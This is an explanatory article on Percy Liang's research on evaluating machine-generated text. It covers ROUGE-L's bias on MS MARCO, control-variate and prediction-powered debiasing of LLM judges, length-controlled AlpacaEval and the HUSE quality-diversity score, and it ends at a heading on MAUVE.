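# Percy Liang on evaluating generated text: debiased metrics, HUSE and news summarization

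## How is machine-written text scored, and what was wrong with the scores?

Natural language generation is the branch of computing that deals with programs that write text, such as news summaries, answers to questions, translations and replies in a conversation. People who build these programs need a score to tell whether a new version writes better than the old one. A cheap score that also agrees with readers' judgments has been hard to find.

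Percy Liang co-wrote three studies of this problem. Liang is a professor of computer science and, according to Stanford University's *Percy Liang* page, directs the university's Center for Research on Foundation Models, which studies large models that people can adapt to many tasks. In the earliest of the studies, Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang (2018), in *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation*, asked how far a computed score can cut the cost of asking people without distorting the result. A year later Hashimoto, Zhang and Liang (2019), in *Unifying Human and Statistical Evaluation for Natural Language Generation*, proposed HUSE, a single score for the quality and the variety of a program's writing. Liang is the last author of both papers, a place that usually goes to the senior researcher. On the news summarization study Liang is fourth of six authors. There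 Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization*, found that people rated the standard human-written summaries below most of the machine ones. The preprint dates from January 2023 and the journal version from January 2024. (The Zhang of 2019 is Hugh Zhang; the Zhang of 2023 is Tianyi Zhang.)

Liang's best-known work on evaluation is a different project, HELM. Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022), in *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, ran 30 language models through 42 test scenarios under the same conditions. On 16 core scenarios they measured up to seven qualities, including accuracy, fairness and toxicity. Before HELM, models had results on an average of 17.9% of those core scenarios. Bommasani, Liang and Lee (2022), in *Language Models are Changing AI*, announced the release on 17 November 2022, years after the 2018 and 2019 papers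 and about two months before the summarization preprint. Five of the preprint's six authors also worked on HELM, and Zhang and colleagues recruited raters for the preprint whom the HELM team had already vetted. Stanford has kept extending HELM since. Mai and Attia (2025), in *HELM Long Context*, added a leaderboard for models that read very long inputs.

### Ways of scoring a text

Most writing tasks have no answer key, because many different texts would be acceptable. A dialogue program, for example, can produce several plausible replies to the same message (Celikyilmaz, Clark and Gao, 2020, *Evaluation of Text Generation*). Nobody can list every acceptable reply or summary in advance, so a computer cannot check an output by looking it up.

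People can usually tell good text from bad, and human evaluation means asking them and averaging their answers. They may rate each text on a scale, often from 1 to 5, or pick the better of two. Celikyilmaz and colleagues call this the gold standard, but they also say it is slow, expensive and run inconsistently. In one sample of papers, only 57% reported how many people had taken part. The time required was already a complaint in 2004, when Lin introduced an automatic alternative in *ROUGE* and cited an estimate that even simple manual grading at a large summarization contest would take more than 3,000 hours.

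An automatic metric is a score that a program computes without human judges. Most older metrics measure how similar the machine's output is to a reference text, which is a human-written output that comes with the dataset.

ROUGE-L, one of the metrics in Lin's package, shows how crude the comparison can be. It looks for the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. Call the length of that sequence L. Dividing L by the number of words in the reference gives recall (how much of the reference the output covers), and dividing it by the number of words in the output gives precision (how much of the output matches). ROUGE-L combines the two:

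ROUGE-L = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

This version gives both equal weight; Lin's general formula lets the user favor one of them.

Lin's example compares the output "police kill the gunman" with the reference "police killed the gunman". The longest sequence they share is "police … the gunman", which is three words. Both sentences have four words, so precision and recall are both 3/4 and the score is 0.75. The output "the gunman kill police" shares only two words in order with the reference and gets 0.5. The lower score seems fair, since this output reverses who killed whom.

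ROUGE-L measures shared wording, which is only loosely related to shared meaning, so it scores other sentences less sensibly. "Police never killed the gunman" contradicts the reference but contains all of its words in order. Its recall is 1, its precision is 4/5, and its score is about 0.89, higher than that of the harmless change of tense. "Officers shot the attacker dead" means nearly the same as the reference but scores about 0.22, because the two share only the word "the".

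Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts text it did not see in training, so lower is better. It does not involve comparing outputs. The model assigns a probability to each word that actually comes next, and perplexity is the inverse of the geometric average of those probabilities. A model that gives every actual word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10. Perplexity can reveal that a model produces only a narrow range of sentences, because such a model will give low probability to much of what people write. But it is a poor guide to quality. Hashimoto and colleagues point out that if an otherwise perfect model cannot produce one sentence in the test set, its perplexity becomes infinite, although no reader would notice. Human raters can judge quality but miss a lack of variety, so they will give good marks to a model that copies sentences from its training data.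 HUSE was an attempt to measure both quality and variety.

A more recent option is to train or instruct a model to judge the text. Celikyilmaz and colleagues describe learned metrics as "digital judges that simulate human judges". An LLM judge is a large language model that takes an output, sometimes with a reference or a rival output, and returns a score or a preference. It can recognize a paraphrase that ROUGE-L would miss, but it is still an automatic metric and has to be checked against human judgments. Chaganty and colleagues reported in 2018 that the learned metrics of the time had trouble generalizing to different kinds of systems.

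### Bias and variance

A score can be wrong because of variance, which makes it change from one run to the next, or bias, which pushes it in the same direction every time. Collecting more data reduces variance but not bias.

Suppose a question-answering system gets 70% of its answers right. An evaluator picks 100 answers at random and has a careful person check each one. In about 19 runs out of 20, the result will fall between 61% and 79%. Checking 400 answers halves that spread. This procedure is an unbiased estimator because its results average 70% over many runs. In practice, judges also disagree about the same answer. This annotator variance adds noise, but it also averages out as judgments accumulate.

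A metric used in place of the person might pass none of the wrong answers but only half of the right ones, because the other half use different words from the reference. The score would then be about 35%. Scoring a million answers would make that figure very precise but would not correct the error.

If this error were constant, the metric could still be used to compare systems, since each would lose the same share of its right answers. But when the error differs between systems, the metric can rank them wrongly. Suppose a second system gets only 60% right but stays close to the reference's phrasing, so the metric passes nine in ten of its right answers. It scores 54%, which is higher than the first system's score, even though the first system gets more answers right.

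Human evaluation is noisy and expensive, while automatic metrics are nearly free but biased. Chaganty and colleagues tried to combine the two with control variates, a statistical technique that uses the metric to cancel some of the noise in human judgments without adding the metric's bias. They first examined how biased the metrics were.

### ROUGE-L on MS MARCO

Their case study used MS MARCO, a dataset in which a system gets a question and up to ten paragraphs of context and writes an answer in its own words. They obtained the outputs of four systems and paid crowdworkers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, about $0.40 per answer to check them. The workers first said whether the answer was plausible. If it was, they marked whether each paragraph supported it and highlighted the words that justified their decision. An answer counted as correct if at least one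 paragraph supported it.

System-level correlation measures whether systems with higher average ROUGE-L scores also have higher average scores in these human judgments. Instance-level correlation measures whether, within one system, the answers that people approve of get higher ROUGE-L scores. A correlation of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. ROUGE-L agreed well with the human judgments at the system level, but at the instance level the correlation was 0.31 for a system called fastqa. ROUGE-L therefore accounts for about a tenth (0.31 squared) of the variation in the human judgments of that system's answers.

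Some of that gap comes from the people. Disagreement between annotators drags down any correlation on single answers and washes out in an average. The system-level result also rests on very few points, since the four systems were two pairs of close relatives. But annotator noise cannot explain the pattern that appears when the answers of all the systems are put together. Chaganty and colleagues sorted 1,455 unique responses by whether people found them correct and whether ROUGE-L was above or below 0.5:

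| | ROUGE-L above 0.5 | ROUGE-L below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 285 (19.6%) | 815 (56.0%) |
| Incorrect | 19 (1.3%) | 336 (23.1%) |

Almost all the scoring errors were low scores for correct answers. Of the 1,100 correct answers, 815 (about 74%) scored below 0.5, while only 19 of the 355 incorrect answers scored high.

The table's columns also show that a high ROUGE-L score is informative, since 94% of the answers that got one were correct. A score below 0.5 means very little, because 71% of those answers were also correct, compared with 76% of all answers.

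The individual cases resemble the invented sentences about the gunman. Asked to define onomatopoeia, one system described naming a thing by vocally imitating its sound, with "buzz" and "hiss" as examples. This good definition scored 0.23 because the reference was worded differently. Asked at what stage of pregnancy one can feel a fetus move, two systems answered "37 to 41 weeks", which is wrong, but they scored a perfect 1.0 because the reference gave the same wrong answer. Bad references turned out to be a much larger problem than this one example suggests.

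### Why a metric that ranks well can still mislead

Averaging explains how a metric this poor on single answers could put whole systems in the right order. An answer's ROUGE-L score depends partly on whether it is correct and partly on how it happens to be worded. If two systems phrase things in roughly similar ways, wording affects their average scores about equally over a thousand answers, and the remaining difference reflects correctness.

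A developer improving one system, by contrast, can change the wording of particular answers without changing their correctness. The MS MARCO counts give a rough idea of the incentives. If the developer fixes 100 wrong answers, the number scoring above 0.5 rises from about 5 to about 26, a gain of 21, assuming the repaired answers resemble the existing correct ones. If the developer instead rewords 100 correct but low-scoring answers to match the references, all 100 could score above 0.5 without any benefit to users. A person or training algorithm that selects changes by ROUGE-L will therefore tend to find rewordings rather than corrections.

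*Mind the Gap* (Conroy and Dang, 2008) found a gap between automatic scores and human grades in the 2005 to 2007 summarization contests of the Document Understanding Conference, run by the US standards agency NIST. Each system received 25 to 50 news articles and a question, and had to write an answer of at most 250 words. NIST's assessors wrote summaries for the same topics and graded all the summaries, human and machine, from 1 to 5 on how well their content met the need for information. Over the three years, the best systems caught up with the human writers on ROUGE, within statistical error, but the assessors still graded every system significantly lower than the human writers.

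Chaganty and colleagues, citing this work, write that the systems "had hardly improved on human evaluation". That is a little too strong, since Conroy and Dang report that the systems' human grades also rose as a group, though not enough to close the gap with human-written summaries. Part of that gap arose because assessors sometimes graded their own summaries and gave them higher grades. In 2007 they gave their own summaries an average of 4.87 and other people's 4.65. This favoritism is small compared with the whole gap, since even the systems that ended their summaries properly averaged 2.79 that year.

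Those endings are one example of what ROUGE missed. In 2007, 17 systems broke off mid-sentence and 15 finished with a complete sentence. Graders scored the first group lower, at 2.46 against 2.79. On ROUGE-2, a relative of ROUGE-L that counts shared pairs of adjacent words, the two groups averaged 0.092 and 0.098, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A team tuning its system on ROUGE therefore had little reason to fix the problem. Yet the system-level correlation looked excellent, with one ROUGE variant reaching about 0.98 for the 2005 contest across human and machine summarizers together.

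System-level agreement can also fail when a new kind of system arrives, because chance differences in wording no longer average out. Zhang and colleagues compared ROUGE-L with human ratings of relevance on a standard set of CNN and Daily Mail articles. The rank correlation across systems was 0.72, so the two rankings agreed on about 86% of pairs. The mistakes were uneven, with ROUGE-L scoring older models trained on the dataset's own reference summaries above general-purpose large language models, including some whose summaries people found more relevant. Among the large language models alone, a ROUGE-L lead of more than 0.05 usually went with better human ratings. The metric was still of some use for comparing similar systems, but it was least reliable for judging whether the new models had overtaken the old, the question most people were asking at the time.

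## Can an automatic metric make human evaluation cheaper without biasing it?

When people rate a random sample of a system's outputs, part of the error comes from which outputs were sampled. The sample may happen to contain more good answers than the system usually gives. An automatic metric can help detect some of this error, because the evaluator can run it on every output for free and check whether the rated outputs score higher than the rest. If they do, the average human rating is probably too high, and the evaluator can lower it a little. A metric used this way is called a control variate. As far as Chaganty and colleagues knew, they were the first to apply the technique to language evaluation.

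### How the estimator works

Let f(z) be the true quality of an output z, meaning the average judgment of an unlimited number of people. The evaluator wants the average of f over all of a system's outputs but can only observe y, one person's judgment of one output. Averaging n such judgments gives an unbiased estimate with variance

(σf² + σa²) / n

Here σf² is the variance of true quality from one output to the next, and σa² is the annotator variance.

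Now add a metric g. The evaluator computes g on all the outputs and standardizes it, which means shifting and rescaling the scores so that they average 0 and have a variance of 1. The control variates estimate is the average, over the rated outputs only, of

y − α × g(z)

where α is the covariance of f and g, a measure of how strongly they rise and fall together. Because g averages 0 over all the outputs, subtracting a multiple of it adds no bias, however bad the metric is. If the metric has nothing to do with quality, α is 0 and the formula turns back into a plain average.

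For ROUGE-L on the MS MARCO answers, α is about 0.12. Suppose people approve 70 of 100 rated answers, and the average ROUGE-L score of those 100 answers is a tenth of a standard deviation above the system's overall average. The estimated approval rate then drops by 1.2 percentage points, to 68.8%. This adjustment is small compared with the plain average's standard error of about 5 points.

The method depends on having metric scores for outputs that no person has rated. If the evaluator had metric scores only for the 100 rated answers, they would have to standardize g on those answers. The average of g over them would then be exactly 0, so there would be nothing to subtract.

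In practice the evaluator has to estimate α from the rated outputs, which brings back a slight bias. This bias shrinks faster than the random error as the number of judgments grows. With four times as many judgments, the bias falls to about a quarter of its size, but the random error falls only to half.

### How much it can save

Subtracting αg changes the variance of the quality term from σf² to σf² − α². If ρ is the correlation between the metric and true quality, α² equals ρ²σf², so the variance of the new estimate is

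(σf² × (1 − ρ²) + σa²) / n

The metric removes some of the variation between outputs but none of the annotator variance, because its score for an output doesn't depend on whether a strict or a lenient person rated it.

Data efficiency is the first variance divided by the second. Writing γ for σa²/σf², the annotator variance relative to the variance of true quality, it is

data efficiency = (1 + γ) / (1 − ρ² + γ)

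The share of human judgments saved is therefore ρ²/(1 + γ). Chaganty and colleagues measured a γ of 0.95 for the correctness of MS MARCO answers, so judges' disagreements about an answer were nearly as large as the real differences between answers.

| Correlation ρ | Judgments saved at γ = 0.95 | Judgments saved with noiseless judges (γ = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.31 | 5% | 10% |
| 0.71 | 26% | 50% |
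| 0.99 | 50% | 98% |
| 1.00 | 51% | 100% |

The first row uses the correlation for ROUGE-L and the fastqa system. Without annotator noise, ρ would probably be a little higher. According to the paper, halving the cost requires a correlation of about 0.71, but that holds only if the human judgments are noiseless. At the measured γ, the required correlation is 0.99, and even a perfect metric has a data efficiency of only 2.05. For summary fluency ratings, γ was 1.23, so no metric could halve the cost.

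Even a perfect metric does not make people unnecessary, because a correlation of 1 only means that the metric gets the differences between outputs right. People still have to establish the overall level, and their judgments are noisy.

### Could a better formula do more?

Chaganty and colleagues proved that the control variates estimator has the lowest worst-case variance of any unbiased estimator that uses only the human judgments and the standardized metric scores. The worst case is taken over all distributions of judgments and scores with the same σf², σa² and α.

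The proof has two steps. First, the calculation above used only the three fixed values, so the control variates estimator has the same variance on every one of the distributions. Second, on at least one of those distributions, no unbiased estimator has a lower variance. The proof uses one in which true quality, the metric and the annotator noise are all Gaussian (bell-shaped). In that case the estimate captures all the information in the data about the average, and the Lehmann–Scheffé theorem implies that no unbiased estimator has a lower variance. No unbiased estimator can therefore have a lower worst-case variance across the distributions.

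The theorem assumes that the evaluator knows α, picks outputs at random and gets independent judgments. The experiments did not quite meet the last assumption, since one crowdworker may rate many outputs and be harsh on all of them. Modeling individual annotators statistically might therefore cut costs further. Choosing which outputs to rate might also help, for example by sending people the ones on which the metric is least reliable. An evaluator could also just rank systems instead of estimating absolute scores. Otherwise, cutting costs further requires a better metric or less noisy judgments.

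### What the experiment found

Chaganty and colleagues collected about 10,000 human judgments in advance so that they could simulate evaluations of different sizes. Some judgments were of the MS MARCO answers. For the rest, crowdworkers judged the language quality, but not the content, of summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles. The metrics were BLEU, ROUGE and METEOR, which measure word overlap, and VecSim, which compares numerical representations of sentences.

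The estimator reduced the number of human judgments needed by 7% to 13%, depending on the task, the system and the question workers were asked. At $0.40 per answer, a 1,000-answer evaluation would cost $28 to $52 less than the usual $400. The savings also depended on the metric. For one question-answering system, replacing VecSim with ROUGE raised the data efficiency from 1.03 to 1.16.

They also projected the data efficiency with better judges or a better metric. Noiseless judges with the existing metrics would give 1.42 to 1.69, and a perfect metric with the existing judges would give 2.38 to 7.25. The second range is too optimistic, because the paper's own formula and measured values of γ cap the efficiency at about 3.8 even for the least noisy task. The likely cause is that the "perfect metric" was the average of the same two or three judgments it was meant to predict, so it shared their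 noise. That would inflate the efficiency by a factor of 1.5 to 2, enough to explain the 7.25. The first range probably includes the benefit of removing the judges' noise as well as the benefit of the metric, since the correlations implied by the measured savings are too low for the metric alone to produce it.

### Does post-editing pay?

Changing the task can make workers' judgments less noisy. When workers rated the overall quality of a summary from 1 to 3, γ was 1.00. It fell to 0.36 when they instead edited the summary to improve it and the researchers counted how much they had changed. But editing cost about $0.40 per summary, compared with about $0.15 for rating.

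At those prices, post-editing costs about 1.8 times as much as rating for the same precision relative to the spread of true quality. The number of judgments needed is proportional to 1 + γ, so multiplying by the price gives relative costs of 0.15 × 2.00 = 0.30 for ratings and 0.40 × 1.36 = 0.54 for edits. A metric helps post-editing more, but with the data efficiencies measured for one summarizer (1.06 for ratings and 1.15 for edits), post-editing still costs about 1.7 times as much. If the metric correlated equally well with both kinds of judgment, the two methods would cost the same at a correlation of about 0.99.

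This comparison may be somewhat unfair to post-editing. The workers who gave the ratings also had to edit any summary they marked down, and Chaganty and colleagues found that this requirement made the ratings more consistent. Ratings collected alone might be noisier, though γ would have to exceed 2.6 before edits became cheaper.

Post-editing also changes what the evaluator measures, from how good a reader finds a text to how much repair it needs. A dull but grammatical summary may need no repair at all, so even a precise measure of repair is no substitute for readers' judgments of quality.

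### Using an LLM judge as the metric

The 2018 estimator accepts any score as g, so LLM judges can replace ROUGE. *Accelerating Unbiased LLM Evaluation via Synthetic Feedback* (Zhou, Song and Zanette, 2025) uses control variates to estimate win rates, the share of cases in which people prefer one chatbot's reply to another's. Its main data came from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between two anonymous replies. The best untuned judges, GPT-4 and a smaller model called ArmoRM-8B, each reduced the number of human votes needed by 12.2% on average. Another small judge, tuned on votes about other chatbots, reduced it by 24.8%. On a second dataset, MT Bench, the best reductions were 11.9% without tuning and 12.6% with it.

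Zhou and colleagues define the saving as the squared correlation between the judge's scores and individual human votes, which is equal to the 2018 formula. Annotator noise is unrelated to the metric, so the covariance of g with a single judgment is still α, while the variance of a single judgment is σf² + σa². The squared correlation is therefore α²/(σf² + σa²), which is ρ²/(1 + γ).

GPT-4 and ROUGE both saved around a tenth, but they were used on different tasks, so the similar savings don't show that GPT-4 was no better a metric. Choosing between two good replies is partly a matter of taste, so γ may be much higher for that task than for checking whether an answer is correct. If γ were 3, for example, even a perfect metric could save only 25%.

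Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, point out that the 2018 method is essentially the same as prediction-powered inference, a framework that Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues published in 2023. In its basic form, the evaluator averages the judge's scores on the unrated outputs, then adds the average difference between the human and judge scores on the rated ones. The added term corrects the judge's bias. A later version, PPI++, gives the judge's scores a weight λ, and the estimate becomes

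human average + λ × (judge's average on unrated outputs − judge's average on rated outputs)

This is the same control variates adjustment, with λ in place of α. The newer framework also covers quantities such as medians and regression coefficients, and it accounts for the number of unrated outputs. An evaluator with as many unrated outputs as rated ones gets half of the possible saving, and one with a hundred times as many gets 99% of it.

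Divekar (2026), in *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference*, estimated how many of a search engine's top four results were relevant. Adding Claude 3 Sonnet's judgments of 60,000 queries to 30 human-labeled ones cut the standard error from 4.45 to 3.50, about what 48 human labels would give on their own. The model's judgments cost $946, or more than $50 per human label saved. Using only 3,000 queries worked nearly as well and should have cost about $47, or less than $3 per label saved.

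### The twofold ceiling

Dorner and colleagues also proved a limit on how much any such correction can save. They consider yes-or-no scores, such as whether an answer is correct. If the judge agrees with the truth at least half the time, but no more often than the evaluated model gets its answers right, the squared correlation between the judge's scores and the true ones is at most 0.5. The data efficiency of any unbiased method is then at most 2, no matter how many outputs the judge scores. (For yes-or-no scores they also strengthened the 2018 theorem. The optimally weighted estimator has the lowest variance in every case, not just in the worst one.)

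A judge that usually agrees with the truth isn't necessarily useful, because the better the model, the easier it is to agree by approving nearly everything. Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 answers right and the judge makes 10 mistakes. A judge that approved everything would make 10 mistakes and be useless. In the best case, the judge catches all 10 wrong answers but also rejects 10 right ones, which gives a squared correlation of 0.44 and a data efficiency of 1.8.

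In their experiments on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and on MT Bench, the best possible efficiency with yes-or-no scores was below 2, often well below, except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Letting the judge express uncertainty raised the efficiency, but it stayed below 2 for the strongest models.

This ceiling comes from the judge's mistakes, whereas the cap of 2.05 on MS MARCO came from noise in the human judgments and would apply even to a perfect metric. Better judges do not automatically raise the ceiling, since the models being tested improve too, but it does rise when judging is easier than answering. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the evaluated model, the ceiling is 4. An evaluator can also improve the sampling, for example by dividing the outputs into groups and correcting each separately. Even then, Dorner and colleagues found that at the frontier,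 using the judge rarely gained more than a factor of two over human labels sampled from the same groups.

### Correcting judges in 2026

Many researchers still skip the correction. They check that an LLM judge agrees well with people on a small sample, then run their statistics on the judge's raw scores. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) found in simulations that this practice produces too many false discoveries, and that for many measures of agreement the risk is highest when agreement is "almost perfect". The paper recommends prediction-powered inference instead. Its rule of thumb is that a judge is worthwhile if the squared correlation between its scores and human labels is at least 0.4, and too poor to use if it is below 0.2. None of the off-the-shelf judges that Zhou and colleagues tried would reach 0.4. The estimator protects against a bad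 judge in large samples, but with few human labels the error in estimating λ can cancel a small gain.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, prefer an older correction from medical testing. It uses the judge's sensitivity (the share of right answers it passes) and specificity (the share of wrong answers it rejects):

true accuracy = (pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

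A judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 will pass 60% of the answers of a model that is right half the time. The formula corrects this 0.6 to 0.3/0.6 = 0.5. The human-labeled answers may come from a dataset with a different share of right answers, which would bias prediction-powered inference, but the corrected estimate has higher variance. On Chatbot Arena comparisons, none of seven judges, including Claude Opus 4.6, made this method more precise than simply averaging the same number of human labels. GPT-4.1-mini did on AlpacaEval, an easier task. The Arena result is consistent with the savings reported by Zhou and colleagues, because their estimator can give the judge less weight when its scores are uninformative.

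Evaluators using the medical correction may also be tempted to measure a judge's error rates once and reuse them for every model. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested this shortcut on two small models. On biology questions, one judge's sensitivity and specificity summed to 1.53 for one model's answers but only 1.18 for the other's, where 1 means no information. With shared error rates, one comparison in the study confidently ranked the less accurate model higher. PPI++ with separate human labels for each model was more reliable, but collecting those labels reduces some of the savings.

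The 2018 theorem also assumed random sampling, but ranking websites often use earlier votes to choose which models to compare next. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (Sargent, Sun and colleagues, 2026) extends the correction to this case by giving more weight to votes on pairs that the website was unlikely to choose. In simulations, the method cut evaluation costs by up to 53%, though part of that saving can come from comparing cheaper models rather than collecting fewer human votes. The paper also proves that with an imperfect judge, the website must keep some random sampling of human votes for its rankings to stay reliable.

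### Removing one known bias

Liang later worked on a quite different correction in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024). The AlpacaEval benchmark uses GPT-4 Turbo to compare a model's replies to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model, and reports a win rate. GPT-4 Turbo favors long replies. The baseline model's win rate against its own normal replies was 22.9% when it was told to be concise and 64.3% when it was told to be detailed.

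They fitted a logistic regression that predicts the judge's preference from which model wrote the reply, how difficult the instruction is and how much the two replies differ in length. They then set the length term to zero and recomputed the win rate to estimate what the judge would have preferred if the replies had been equally long. The baseline's win rate then ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%. Across 38 models, the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98.

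This correction needs no new human judgments, so a developer can use it every day. But without human judgments, it cannot detect a bias that its designers did not think of. Dubois and colleagues say they do not address a judge's other faults, such as favoring its own replies, although the same regression could include terms for some of them. Correcting for length can also remove a real difference in quality, since a longer answer is sometimes better because it contains more. The correction also created a new way to cheat. When Dubois and colleagues cut most of GPT-4's replies to a few characters, the ordinary win rate was 3.7% but the length-corrected rate was 25.9%. A safeguard they added to the regression reduced that only to 12.2%.

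## Can one score catch both bad writing and lack of variety?

Debiasing can make an average human rating cheaper or more accurate, but even a perfectly accurate average would not expose a model that copies its training data. Perplexity would, but it barely rises when a model occasionally produces gibberish. If a model writes like a person 90% of the time and produces gibberish the other 10%, it gives every real sentence 90% of the probability it should, which raises its perplexity on a 20-word sentence by only about 0.5%.

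Hashimoto and colleagues reviewed 26 papers on text generation from ACL 2018, a leading conference on language processing. Fourteen combined human evaluation with some measure of diversity, six used human evaluation alone and six used no human evaluation. When the diversity measure was perplexity, the two evaluations almost always covered different outputs. Researchers computed perplexity on the model's full range of sentences but showed raters the results of beam search, which looks for the most probable text. The system then seemed both varied and good, though no single set of its outputs was both. Another common measure counted distinct word sequences across all outputs, but a model with one memorized reply per prompt can do well on that.

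People also find it hard to judge variety directly. In *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation*, Tevet and Berant (2020) found that crowdworkers rated a varied set of replies as low in diversity if the replies were bad, and struggled with sets of more than ten.

### The best possible classifier

The 2019 paper starts with a classifier that has to guess whether a text, chosen by coin toss, is a reference or a model's output. The classifier can recognize the model's outputs if they are gibberish, and it can recognize human sentences of a kind the model never writes. The ideal score, L\*, is twice the error rate of the best possible classifier, so it is 0 if that classifier is always right and 1 if it can do no better than chance.

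The best classifier needs only two numbers about a text y: its probability under the reference distribution, p_ref(y), and its probability under the model, p_model(y). Both sources are equally likely beforehand, so by Bayes' rule the chance that y is a reference text is

p_ref(y) / (p_ref(y) + p_model(y))

The best guess is therefore whichever source gives y the higher probability, and no other fact about the text can improve on it. The guess is wrong when y came from the other source, which happens with probability ½ × min(p_ref(y), p_model(y)). Adding this up over all texts and doubling it gives

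L\* = Σ min(p_ref(y), p_model(y)) = 1 − ½ Σ |p_ref(y) − p_model(y)|

The subtracted term is the total variation distance, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are, so L\* is the overlap between them. For tasks with a prompt, the score is an average over prompts. The model that produces gibberish one time in ten gets 0.9. A model that is perfect except that it cannot produce 1% of what people write gets 0.99, although its perplexity is infinite.

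Suppose the reference distribution consists of four equally likely sentences and the model always writes the first one. All four are equally typical of human writing, so a classifier that uses only ratings can't distinguish the model's sentences from the references. It is wrong half the time, and the score is a perfect 1. A classifier that also uses the model's probabilities will attribute the first sentence to the model and the other three to people. It is wrong only when the first sentence came from the references, which happens one time in eight, so the score is 0.25.

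### From the ideal score to HUSE

Researchers can usually compute p_model, the probability that a model generates a given sentence, but nobody knows p_ref, the probability that a human writes it. HUSE (Human Unified with Statistical Evaluation) replaces p_ref with human ratings. Twenty crowdworkers rate how typical each sentence is, choosing among six options from "Invalid" to "Very Typical", and their ratings are averaged. On short Reddit comments, which recur often enough for their frequency to be measured, the average rating had a correlation of 0.92 with the logarithm of that frequency. The same check is not possible for news headlines because most appear only once.

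The second number is the logarithm of the model's probability for the sentence, divided by the sentence's length. The evaluator uses the two numbers to plot 100 reference and 100 model sentences as points on a plane, rescales the axes to have equal variance, and guesses the source of each point from its 16 nearest neighbors among the other 199. HUSE is twice the share of wrong guesses. The researchers paid a dollar for 25 ratings, so the 4,000 ratings for one model would cost $160.

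Replacing p_ref with ratings loses information, so a classifier that uses the ratings cannot do better than the best classifier that uses p_ref. Apart from sampling error, HUSE is therefore never lower than L\*. A low HUSE shows that a model differs from the references, but HUSE may be high only because the ratings were too noisy to reveal the difference.

Running the same procedure on the ratings alone gives HUSE-Q, the quality score. Whatever the model's probabilities add to the classifier's success counts as a lack of diversity:

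HUSE-D = 1 + HUSE − HUSE-Q

In the example with four sentences, HUSE-Q would be 1 and HUSE-D would be 0.25.

### What lowering the temperature does

Hashimoto and colleagues tested models that wrote news headlines from articles (the summarization task), the last sentences of short stories, replies to Reddit comments, and single sentences of news text without any prompt. They also varied the temperature t. A model samples each word in proportion to its learned probability raised to the power 1/t, so at t = 1 it uses the learned probabilities unchanged. At t = 0.7, a word that was ten times as likely as another becomes about 27 times as likely, so the model picks likely words more often.

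| Task and method | HUSE | HUSE-Q | HUSE-D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarization, t = 1.0 | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.95 |
| Summarization, t = 0.7 | 0.26 | 0.92 | 0.34 |
| Story endings, t = 1.0 | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.91 |
| Story endings, retrieval | 0.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Reddit replies, t = 1.0 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Reddit replies, t = 0.7 | 0.49 | 0.92 | 0.57 |
| Unprompted news sentences, t = 1.0 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.98 |

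(The paper prints 1.02 for the last HUSE-D, but its own formula gives 0.98. Swapping HUSE and HUSE-Q would produce 1.02.)

Lowering the summarization model's sampling temperature raised its quality score from 0.58 to 0.92 but cut its diversity from 0.95 to 0.34, which halved its overall score. Human ratings alone would have shown a great improvement. At the lower temperature, the model was very unlikely to write the real headline "NFL's Bills shake up front office", because it gave a very low probability to "front office", an unusual way to refer to a team's president and general manager. Raters found the model's own headline for that article just as typical as the real one.

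For Reddit replies, the overall score fell only from 0.56 to 0.49. With 200 sentences, each score has a standard error of about 0.06, so this drop could easily be due to chance. The shift from diversity to quality is much too large to be due to chance.

The retrieval system, which copied the ending of the most similar story in the training data, comes closest to the plagiarism that human evaluation misses. Raters preferred its endings to the neural model's, but the classifier could tell the copied endings from the reference endings every time.

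### Where HUSE falls short

HUSE needs the model's probability for sentences that the model did not write, and companies often do not provide this for their chat models. For a model that reasons before it answers, the probability of an answer is a sum over every line of reasoning that could lead to it, which is impractical to compute. Hashimoto and colleagues also tested only single sentences, and rating the typicality of a whole essay would be much harder.

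The quality score, HUSE-Q, actually measures typicality. The rating form places correct responses that would surprise the reader just above "Invalid", so an original headline can lower HUSE-Q even if readers would enjoy it. More generally, HUSE penalizes any departure from the references, including an improvement. The paper allows for references written by experts, but an evaluator would have to collect them.

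HUSE also gives lost quality and lost diversity the same weight. Hugh Zhang, one of HUSE's two first authors, later separated them in *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation* (Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues, 2020). The paper defDefines the goal as average human rating plus λ times entropy, a measure of how widely a model spreads its probability. The weight λ depends on the task and can be close to zero for translation but should be high for conversation. The team compared sampling methods using more than 38,000 ratings of text from GPT-2, a 2019 language model. The methods performed about equally well when diversity mattered most, but nucleus sampling, which draws each word only from the most probable candidates, was best when quality mattered more. Raters preferred more probable text only up to a point, beyond which it began to repeat itself.

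The 2019 experiments left open whether a model could gain quality without losing overall score. *Improved Natural Language Generation via Loss Truncation* (Kang and Hashimoto, 2020) showed that a change in training could achieve this. More than a third of the headlines in the dataset contained facts missing from the article, and ordinary training forces a model to assign probability to such headlines. After an initial phase of normal training, Kang and Hashimoto skipped the 60% of examples that the model predicted worst. HUSE-Q rose from 0.58 to 0.70 while HUSE-D fell only from 0.98 to 0.88, so HUSE rose from 0.55 to 0.58. With the normally trained model, nucleus sampling reached a HUSE of only 0.32, and beam search 0.04.

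### MAUVE

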